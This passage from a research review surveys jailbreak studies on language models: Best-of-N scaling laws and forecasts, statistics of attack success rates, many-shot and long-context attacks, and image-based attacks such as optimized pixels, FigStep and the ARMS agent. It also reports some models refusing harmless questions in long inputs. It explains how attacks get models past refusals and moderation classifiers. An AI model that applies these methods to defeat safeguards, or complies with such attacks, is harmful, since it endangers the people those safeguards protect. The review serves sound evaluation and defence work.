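where $K$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, and it appears as a straight line when both axes of a graph are logarithmic. Once the ASR is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of requests that have resisted every attempt. The constant $b$ determines how quickly that share falls. Using 1,000 attempts to forecast the results at 7,200 or 10,000, they were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

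The pattern is odd, because the formula for a single request predicts something else. Its chance of surviving $K$ attempts is $(1-p)^K$, which falls exponentially and so much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests behave this way in Hughes and colleagues' data. The power law appears only in the average, because requests differ so much in difficulty. Three imaginary requests show how this works:

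| Attempts | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.001$ | Average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With repeated attempts, each request goes quickly from unlikely to almost certain to succeed, but the number of attempts this takes varies between requests, so the average success rate climbs slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ when the density of very hard requests, those with success probability $p$ near zero, is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. An exception, Llama 3 8B, supports this explanation. Every request to it succeeded within the allotted attempts, so there was no long tail of very hard ones, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

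The mix of easy and hard requests also determines which of two attacks looks better. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on GPT-4.1 mini with one attempt. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, in which a change in attempts also reversed the order of two attacks, was therefore not an isolated case.

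### Predicting thousands of attempts from a hundred

The formula can underestimate success on the hardest requests if a tester uses success rates observed over only 100 attempts per request. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its observed rate is zero, and the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Its real chance might be one in 500 per attempt, in which case 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

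Feng and colleagues instead estimated how the chances of success were spread across all the requests, assuming that they followed a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. This allows for requests that are breakable but haven't broken yet. If $n$ attempts have produced a known success rate, the forecast for a larger number $K$ is

$$\text{ASR}_K \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha},$$

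where $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve. With an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts and $\alpha = 0.3$, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Across three attackers, two target models and two judges, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had recommended a similar approach over fitting a straight line. The points used to fit the line all come from the same set of attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much less certain than others. The power law may also hold only for large numbers of attempts, so a line fitted to small numbers may have the wrong slope. The paper's method assumes that a request's chance of success stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to attackers that learn from earlier replies.

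*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenged the power law. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of unbroken requests by about a fifth if the exponent is 0.1, and by 99% if it is 2. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore underestimate how many requests eventually break. Hughes and colleagues had seen hints of this, since their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

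Biroli explains the drift with a model in which each request has a barrier to overcome, and the heights of the barriers follow a bell curve. This produces fewer extremely hard requests than a power law would require. He fitted the model to no more than 100 altered versions of each request, then tested its predictions on up to 10,000. His predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Under some judges, a plain power law was off by a factor of 20.

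He also offers an explanation for a sudden acceleration at large numbers of attempts, which Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026). The imaginary requests in the table show the same effect. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share falls from 42% to 12%, but by 10,000 it is only 0.0015%, because even the hardest request in the set has been broken by then. With more requests, the acceleration starts later. The acceleration in Biroli's data is consistent with a limited set of requests, and it need not reflect any change in how the target model behaves. It also depends on the judge. For one Qwen model, it began at around 100 attempts under a lenient judge but hadn't begun by 10,000 under a stricter one.

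The evidence for Biroli's model is good but narrow. He tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their internal representation of the text, which an outsider can't do to a commercial model. The lenient judge was also poor. When people checked a sample of one model's responses that the judge had marked as harmful, they agreed with only 14% of the labels. The predictions held up when he repeated the analysis with the stricter judge. For many purposes the choice between his method and Feng and colleagues' makes little difference. On the smaller Qwen model the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by the time they diverged, fewer than one request in a thousand was expected to have failed on every attempt. The choice matters more to someone worried about the few most dangerous requests, which may also be the hardest to get a model to answer.

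Forecasts over a tenfold increase in attempts have worked reasonably well so far, but forecasts over a hundredfold increase depend heavily on the assumed curve. Either forecast applies only if the attacker, target model, judge and kind of request stay the same.

### How uncertain is a rate from 50 requests?

Even a well-designed test gives a different result with a different sample of requests. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula for this interval works badly for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When no attack succeeds, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly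 implies that there is no uncertainty.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) uses for attacks on AI systems that review code. If $S$ of $n$ requests succeed and $\hat{p} = S/n$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

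with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Suppose 15 of 50 requests succeed, so $\hat{p} = 0.3$. The first two terms add up to 0.338, the term after the $\pm$ sign is 0.133, and the denominator is 1.077. The interval runs from 19% to 44%. If none of the 50 had succeeded, it would run from 0% to 7%.

Suppose a second attack succeeds on 22 of the same 50 requests, or 44%. Its interval is 31% to 58%, which overlaps with the first. Because both attacks faced the same requests, the tester can compare them request by request, which can reveal a difference even when the intervals overlap. If the second attack succeeded on all 15 requests that the first did, plus seven more, the attacks differed on seven requests and the second succeeded on all seven. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that lopsided only 1.6% of the time. But if the second succeeded on 17 requests that the first didn't, and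 the first on 10 that the second didn't, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 25% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart if a paper publishes only totals.

Small leads are common in recent papers. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested image-based attacks on 100 requests per model. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, its method succeeded on 85% of requests (confidence interval 76.7% to 90.7%) and a rival succeeded on 84%. The paper warns against giving this one-point lead much weight. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the new method led by at least 44 points and the intervals didn't overlap, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the lead.

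Much larger samples are needed when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance is about 19%.

These calculations treat every request as independent, but test sets often contain families of similar requests that tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of requests in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If the 50 requests came from five templates with ten versions each, and $\rho$ were 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 26 independent requests. Neither the calculations nor the correction accounts for a biased judge or for requests that were never harmful, and with those errors, more data would only narrow the interval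 around the wrong number.

### Red teaming without a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend their criticism to red teaming that aims only to show that a failure can happen. This kind of testing can reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, and a developer can start fixing them without knowing how often they occur.

Kaur considers whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. For this question, one failure can outweigh many refusals. If testers reproduce the output, and their procedure would give a false alarm only 5% of the time, the odds that the model can produce it rise by a factor of 20. When the output is rare, a long run of refusals hardly changes those odds, because a model that can produce it would probably have refused too.

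The same failure can support a different conclusion when a tester is estimating a rate. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and sees one failure in 520. On average, the higher rate would produce about five failures and the lower rate between two and three. By Kaur's formula, seeing only one failure shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about seven.

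Reproducing a failure may take several attempts. When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had already worked again, they got a harmful response only about 20% of the time. At that rate, a tester would learn little from a single refusal, but would have an 89% chance of reproducing the failure at least once in ten tries.

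## Do long inputs weaken refusals?

A chatbot might receive the paper-boat question by itself or inside an input as long as a novel. Developers measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. A tester who adds a hundred sample conversations before the question gives the model more examples of complying and makes the input much longer at the same time, and may also change the position of the request.

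Experiments can separate the effects of the number of examples, the length of the input and the position of the request. To test the number of examples, a tester fills the same length with either many short examples or a few long ones. To test length, the tester keeps the number of examples fixed and either makes each one longer or adds filler that contains no examples. To test position, the tester moves the request within the same text.

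### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack with long inputs. The researchers invented dialogues in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, placed up to several hundred of them before the base request, and sent everything as a single message. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 dialogues and worked consistently with 256. About 128 were enough to make all five models they tested, including GPT-4, give harmful answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

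Anil and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. A model that sees ten English words with their French translations will usually translate the eleventh, without any change to the model itself. Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, improved along a similar curve as examples were added, which supports this explanation. The topics of the examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone didn't get Claude to answer requests about deception, but a mixture of examples on every topic except deception worked about as well as examples about deception.

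The curve is a power law. If $n$ is the number of examples and $P$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, then

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = Cn^{-\gamma} + D,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over requests. $C$ reflects how unlikely the answer is to begin with, $\gamma$ is how quickly extra examples help, and $D$ is a floor that more examples can't lower. Unlike the power law for repeated attempts, this one describes a single attempt with a longer and longer prompt.

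If $D$ is zero and $\gamma$ is 0.5, safety training that doubles $C$ means an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised $C$, which made the attack harder to start, but left $\gamma$ about the same, so enough examples would still overcome the training. $\gamma$ also hardly changed when they trained models on harmless responses to attacks with up to ten examples and tested them on attacks with up to 30.

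Changing the prompt worked better in one case. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Putting sample refusals at the start of the prompt reduced this to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues left open whether the warnings would also make the model less useful.

### More examples or just more text?

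In these tests, inputs with more examples were also longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the two. They mainly tested six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 clearly harmful requests. They built three sets of harmful questions and answers, each about 128,000 tokens long, but with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. Results for two of the models show what happens when either quantity stays fixed:

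| Examples | Approximate length in tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 8,000 | 2% | 68% |
| 128 | 32,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 128 | 128,000 | 92% | 88% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 87% | 85% |
| 2,048 | 128,000 | 64% | 80% |

At full length, using 16 times as many examples didn't raise the success rate on either model. With 128 examples, the Qwen model was fairly safe until the input reached full length. The Llama model became much safer between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens and then much less safe, so its safety didn't decline steadily as the input grew.

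These prompts opened with an instruction that was itself a jailbreak. With an ordinary opening instruction and the 512-example set, doubling the length to about $2^{17}$ (131,072) tokens raised the success rate from 10% to 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B, from 4% to 78% on Llama 3.1 70B, and from zero to 22% on Qwen 2.5 14B. The rate reached only 4% on the largest Qwen model and stayed at zero on the two smaller Llama models. All six models have context windows of about this size, so the jump may come from nearing the end of the window rather than from the length itself. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a far longer window, the same doubling raised the rate only from 21% to 31%.

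Kim and colleagues also replaced the harmful examples with filler (harmless questions and answers, essays or meaningless Latin-like text). The filler often worked as well or better, and the researchers concluded that content matters little. Their figures for Llama 3.1 70B are less clear. At full length, the success rate was 85% with harmful examples, 68% with an even mixture and 33% with harmless ones. A single harmless example of roughly 250 tokens raised the rate from 3% to 83%, so great length can't explain that increase. All the filler tests also included the jailbreak instruction, so they show that filler can strengthen another attack, but not that it works alone.

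### Is the power law wrong?

A sudden jump can be consistent with a smooth power law because the two results measure different things. Anil and colleagues' law describes the probability of a particular answer, while Kim and colleagues counted harmful responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that harmful answers became steadily more probable as they added examples, even though the attack success rate stayed near zero. For example, if the log-probability of a long answer rises from $-120$ to $-100$, it becomes almost 500 million times more likely but will still practically never appear.

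Smooth changes in probability can also cause sudden changes in behaviour. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose its most likely next word. If the chance of a compliant opening rises from 49% to 51%, the model can switch from always refusing to always complying.

This doesn't explain why the jump came at the same length with 128 examples as with 2,048. If the number of examples were decisive, the jump should have come at a much shorter length with 2,048. Anil and colleagues' curve can't show whether number or length was responsible, because the two rose together in their tests and a power law in one would also look like a power law in the other. But their result on topics is evidence that the examples' content mattered on Claude 2.0.

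The power law can therefore hold while length has more influence on whether an attack succeeds on some newer models. Safety training may partly explain this. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, and Kim and colleagues found that the 8B version was more vulnerable to harmful examples before it was trained to follow instructions. If training weakens the effect of the examples, any remaining effect of length is easier to see.

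### Harmless text and the position of the request

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded 80 HarmBench requests with harmless text on the same subject, rather than with examples of compliance. The attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral 7B it fell from 58% to 54.5%, even though the model refused less often. Many-shot jailbreaking had a higher success rate on Gemini, at 50%.

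The position of the request had a large effect. In inputs of 20,000 tokens, requests at the start succeeded most often. On Llama, success fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. On Qwen, success was lowest when the request was between a quarter and halfway through, but refusals were also rarest there, apparently because the model often overlooked the request. A judge that only checked for refusals would have rated this position the most dangerous. Benchmarks can account for this by testing more than one position. *LongSafety* (2025), for example, puts each instruction both before and after the long text.

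Shah and colleagues conclude that length itself is a primary cause of weaker refusals, even when the text is harmless. Their own control counts against this, since unrelated filler of the same length had much less effect than text on the subject. They extend the conclusion to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks and build up long histories. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) says it is still unclear which parts of an agent's context weaken its refusals.

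Longer inputs cost more to process, so an attacker on a fixed budget can make fewer attempts. Shah and colleagues assumed that each request takes 100 tokens. If the attacker adds $L$ tokens of surrounding text and can afford $B$ tokens in total, the number of attempts is

$$N = \frac{B}{100 + L}.$$

A budget of 10,000 tokens allows 100 plain attempts, or about nine with 1,000 tokens of added text. The researchers estimated each request's chance of success from 100 runs, then calculated the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts. That chance was highest with 1,000 tokens of added text for the 10,000-token budget and with 10,000 tokens for a 50,000-token budget, where about five long attempts were more likely to produce a success than 500 plain ones.

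The calculation probably underestimates how well plain attempts would do at the larger budget, because it assumes that any request that failed in all 100 runs would also fail in 500 attempts. Shah and colleagues also compared their method with simple repetition, not with Best-of-N. Their result is reasonable evidence that some added text is worth the extra compute on the models they tested, but the exact lengths are less certain.

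### Newer models and agents

More recent tests suggest that many models still respond safely to a plainly stated harmful request in a long input. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) hid 100 AdvBench requests in book text and tested 15 models. They counted a response as safe unless the judge gave it the highest score for harm. When the request appeared in full, the average share of safe responses fell from 100% with no surrounding text to 95% at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

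Models gave safe responses much less often when Fu and colleagues divided the request into pieces, none of which stated it in full. With no surrounding text, only 55% of responses were safe, and at 64,000 tokens this fell to 42%. Dividing the request caused most of the drop, and length added to it. Some models instead became safer with longer inputs. In one version of the test, a Qwen3 model's share of safe responses rose from 29% to 64% as the input grew.

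Results for agents vary even more. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful tasks. GPT-5 kept refusing most of them. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The abstract gives Grok's final rate as 10%, but the results section reports that the rate halved. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok also became much worse at harmless tasks, and Grok's score dropped to zero.

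A model can refuse more often without becoming safer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked models harmless questions that contained a false assumption. The share that Claude Haiku declined to answer rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals might likewise reflect confusion, so a tester needs harmless requests at each length as a control.

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* that agents became safer as their history grew. They gave seven open models up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, before a harmful one. All seven were safer after 20 ordinary tasks than after none. The share of safe outcomes rose from 6% to 58% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 83% to 92% on the largest Gemma 4 model they tested.

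Sun and colleagues then changed parts of the history. When they kept the task requests but deleted the agent's replies, every model still became safer. Replacing both sides with random text improved safety less reliably and left one Qwen3 model slightly less safe than before. They hypothesize that ordinary tasks put the model into the role of a careful agent. The harmful request always came last, which was also the safest position for Llama in Shah and colleagues' tests.

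A history of harmless work is very different from one in which the user repeatedly tries to get unsafe replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh turn of hostile conversations. It adds that the accumulated text may not be the only cause.

The newest models show little effect so far, though the tests are small. *CyberDualEval* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 cybersecurity tasks with and without the context from earlier stages of the work. The earlier context lowered its correct refusals by 3.9 percentage points and didn't change its compliance with legitimate tasks. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested the haystack attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded on 2.5% of 80 requests (95% Wilson interval about 0.7% to 8.7%). Many-shot prompts with 256 examples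 never succeeded, but OpenAI's filters blocked them before the model could answer, so the test doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused.

### Ability, attention or training?

A general loss of ability as inputs grow probably explains some results, such as those for Grok 4 Fast and Mistral, but not all of them. A model that has become worse at everything, including recognizing harm, should also struggle to give a useful harmful answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by dividing harmless requests into pieces in the same way as harmful ones. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, put the harmless requests together correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Only 40% to 53% of its responses to harmful requests were safe, and loss of ability can't explain most of that gap.

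Alternatively, the model may pay too little attention to the parts of the input that should trigger a refusal. Attention is a calculation that determines how much each token influences the model's next step. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen text for harm. In inputs of about 250 words, the classifiers caught 76% of harmful passages on average. When the researchers added harmless text to reach 32,000 words, the classifiers caught 25%. When the researchers instead repeated the harmful passage to fill the same space, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution reduced detection more than length did.

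Chen and colleagues also found that, in six of the classifiers, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five. Artificially strengthening that attention at selected points in the models raised detection by at most 6.4 percentage points, so it is unclear how much of the loss in detection is due to weaker attention. A chatbot's own refusals may also work differently from a classifier. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) provides more direct evidence on chatbots. In its tests, a written safety instruction became less effective as more padding separated it from the harmful request, while safeguards that acted on the model's internal activity at every token kept working.

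Gaps in safety training could produce the same pattern. Shah and colleagues point out that refusals in safety training usually come straight after the request, which may be why a request followed by thousands of harmless words is more likely to succeed. If so, training on long inputs should help. *LongSafety* (2024), which is separate from the 2025 benchmark of the same name, found that such training enabled open models to match or beat commercial ones on a ten-task test, although five of the tasks also appeared in the training data.

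Attention and training are hard to separate because training affects what a model attends to. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that models often can identify the harm but don't always do so. When they let gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, its share of safe responses to divided requests in 64,000-token inputs rose from 12% to 63%. They also read the reasoning that the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote for 16,000-token inputs. The model assembled the request without identifying it as harmful in 73% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 13% at the highest.

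## Do images and speech bypass safeguards that hold for text?

The tests so far have used typed requests, regardless of input length. A user could instead photograph a handwritten note of the paper-boat question or ask it aloud.

Many models that accept pictures have three parts. A vision encoder converts each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A connector translates those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes picture and text together as one sequence. Models that accept sound can work the same way, with an audio encoder that converts short slices of a recording. Other voice systems transcribe the speech first and pass on only the transcript, so any refusal depends on the transcribed words.

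Safety training on typed requests may not carry over to images, because the model converts a picture of a sentence into different numbers than the typed sentence. The model may understand the picture well enough to answer it without triggering a refusal, as Wei and colleagues' idea of narrow coverage predicts. Developers also often add vision to a language model after its safety training, and the extra training on pictures may weaken its refusals.

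Testers use images to attack models by optimizing the pixels, writing the request in the image, or splitting the request's meaning between image and text. These methods differ so much in the access they require and the results they produce that a single success rate for "image attacks" means little.

### Optimized pixels

Here the tester starts with an ordinary picture or random noise and uses gradients to adjust the pixels until the model becomes likely to answer harmful requests. The idea is the same as in GCG, but the search is easier because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, while a word can only be swapped for another. Like GCG, the method needs access to a model's internals, so an outsider again has to build the picture on an open model and hope it also works on the target.

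Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. Each image was meant to work with many different requests, and it always succeeded on the model it was built on. It had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image built on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

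The jailbreak pictures transferred only between near-copies of a model. A picture built on one model raised the harmfulness score of versions trained on extra data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. Training the same model for longer removed most of the effect. A picture built on eight near-copies of a target reached almost the maximum score, but an outsider is unlikely to have that many near-copies of a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had tried hard to make transferable pictures and mostly failed, but they didn't claim it was impossible.

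Tests on a few small models support only limited conclusions. *JaiLIP* (2025), for example, adjusts an image to make harmful text more likely while keeping the image close to the original. On small open models, it drew more toxic replies than earlier methods, according to automatic toxicity classifiers. This is good evidence that those models are vulnerable to someone with full access to them, but weak evidence about large commercial models. A toxic reply also doesn't necessarily help anyone do harm.

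Even among small open models, results on one don't predict results on another well. In a later study, attacks using optimized images succeeded on 100% of malware requests against Gemma 3 12B and under 10% against InternVL3.5 8B.

### Why pictures might not transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation for the failures. Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$, a long list of numbers, and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second model can store the same information in a rotated form and still give the same output for every input. Any change to the input then affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds a change $\delta$ directly to the representation, the outputs change by

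$$w \cdot \delta \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot (Q\delta),$$

where $Q$ is the rotation that relates the two models. If $Q$ is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions, even the best possible $\delta$ for the first model has an effect on the second that averages zero. Its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the shared input for these models, while a picture acts more like a direct change to the model's representation. Their experiments fit this. Adversarial text built on two models that accept pictures succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of 14 other models, but failed completely on some. Adversarial pictures transferred to other models only when the models' representations were already closely aligned.

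Under the theory, attacks can therefore transfer between models that represent pictures in similar ways, and some evidence suggests that many models now do. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using only three open vision encoders, without sending anything to the target models. They changed each colour value by no more than about 6% of its range. Across ten commercial models, 77.1% of the altered pictures led the model to describe something close to a different picture that the researchers had chosen. Asking for more reasoning didn't protect the models, and on GPT-5.5 the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with a lot of it.

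These models misread the images, which is different from complying with a harmful request. The distinction matters less when a model is used to moderate images. When Nie and colleagues altered unsafe images, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

### Later attempts at transferable jailbreaks

Two studies from 2026 report jailbreaks that transfer between models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used one small Qwen model to build a single picture. They moved, rotated and resized it at random during the search, and penalized fine-grained noise, so that it couldn't rely on exact pixel values. They also rewarded answers with the right meaning rather than one exact wording. The finished picture contained shapes resembling letters. On AdvBench requests, the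 picture raised the average jailbreak success rate on five other open models from 6% to 52%. On three small commercial models, with a milder set of requests, the average rose from 20% to 32%.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the more recent study and has the stronger results on leading models. The researchers found two pictures that jailbroke an open Qwen model, then searched for a continuous path of pictures between them that also did so. The average success rate was 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

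Small classifiers trained on the target's own responses guided the search, so this isn't transfer in the same sense. They predicted whether each target would refuse a picture and whether its answer would be harmful. When Zhang and colleagues removed the classifier that predicted refusals, success on InternVL3.5 fell from 70% to 39%. To train the classifiers, an attacker would need to query the target many times before starting, but wouldn't need access to its internals.

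Another doubt is that the test set includes legal and financial questions that a model might reasonably answer. Cui and colleagues left legal, financial and health questions out of one of their test sets for this reason. But without those three categories, the average success rate on GPT-5.6 is still 40%, so they don't explain the result. A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for typed requests on GPT-5.6 or Gemini, though it was about 5% on three open models.

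Attackers can now do more than the failures of 2024 suggested. In published tests, attacks now commonly transfer between open models. Optimized images also affect at least some leading commercial models, but it is less clear how much of that effect remains when the attacker gets no feedback from the target model.

### Written words and split meanings

The other two kinds of picture need no gradients, only an account on a service that accepts images. FigStep, the best-known method for putting words in a picture, uses a picture of a numbered list with empty items and a typed message asking the model to fill them in. In the boat example, the list's heading would name the task. Because the method involves no optimization, the same picture can be sent to any model, though it may not work on all of them.

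A tester can also split the request between an image and text so that neither part reveals it. A photograph of a paper boat and the question "How do I make this?" are each harmless, but together they form a request for the forbidden instructions. A filter that checks the text and the image separately would flag neither.

Wang and colleagues included both kinds in OpenRT. They ran nine image attacks on the ten targets that accept pictures, using requests from HarmBench. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and an attack succeeded only if the response scored 5 out of 5 for harm. These are some of the success rates, with X-Teaming, a text attack in which several models plan a conversation, for comparison:

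| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Words in a picture (FigStep) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 42.5% |
| Risk split between picture and text (HIMRD) | 11.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 70.0% | 3.5% |
| Encoded across picture and text (MML) | 4.5% | 75.0% | 40.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| Text conversation (X-Teaming) | 75.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% | 89.0% | 86.0% |

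Writing the request in an image rarely worked on the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Requests that the model had to piece together from the image and the text worked better on some models than on others. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted one such attack every time but failed against another three-quarters of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that images frequently get past safeguards built for text, but their own figures are mixed. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the nine image attacks had an average success rate of 19%, compared with 11% for the 26 text attacks. On GPT-5.2, the averages were 15% for images and 26% for text. These averages also combine simple attacks with elaborate ones that had very different query and token budgets. Against GPT-5.2, one text method made 9,705 calls, while several templates used fewer than 200,000 tokens in total. A test would have to send the same request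 as text and as an image, with the same number of attempts, to show that the image itself made the difference.

OpenRT has no results for optimized pixels, because Wang and colleagues gave every attack only the access that an ordinary user has.

### ARMS: an attacker that plans its own pictures

OpenRT runs attacks one at a time. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead presents an agent that chooses among 17 attack strategies and combines them. The strategies include drawing a request as a flowchart, hiding it in a picture of an email thread and shuffling pieces of an image. GPT-4o plans the attack and revises it using the judge's score, for up to 30 turns per request. The agent keeps a memory of earlier successes, sorted by type of harm and strategy, which stops it from using the same strategy for every request.

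The targets were Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o, and four sizes of the open model InternVL3. GPT-4o also judged the responses. Three of the six test sets came from public benchmarks. For the other three, the agent's developers generated requests that would break the EU's AI Act, exploit common security flaws in web applications, or commit financial fraud and similar offences. A response in these three sets counted as a success only if it scored 5 out of 5.

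On Claude 4 Sonnet, ARMS scored between 73.8% and 96.0% on the six sets. On one of them, a sample of 60 StrongREJECT requests, it scored 93.3%, compared with 57.7% for X-Teaming, 1.7% for FigStep and zero for plain typed requests. The figures for the public benchmarks are the judge's average scores rather than success rates as other studies define them, so 93.3% doesn't mean that 93.3% of the requests succeeded.

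In one comparison on the generated requests, using o3-mini instead of GPT-4o as the judge raised the success rate from 76.9% to 100%.

ARMS provides good evidence that a determined attacker using images could defeat the leading models of early 2025, but weaker evidence that the images were responsible. FigStep sends one fixed image, while ARMS revises its attack up to 30 times and can spread a request over several messages. This persistence accounts for some of the difference in their results. When Chen and colleagues ran every strategy on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept the best score for each request, the average was 84.0%, compared with 95.2% for ARMS. An attacker could therefore achieve most of ARMS's success by trying every strategy on the list.

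The largest InternVL3 model was then trained on attacks that ARMS had found, each paired with a refusal. The success rate of an older attack that shuffles pictures and text fell from 67.7% to zero, and that of ARMS fell from 98.5% to 69.6%. These drops would be expected if earlier safety training had included too few pictures. But the success rate of X-Teaming, which uses only text, also fell, from 82.7% to 17.3%, so the training seems to have strengthened refusals in general.

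### Speech

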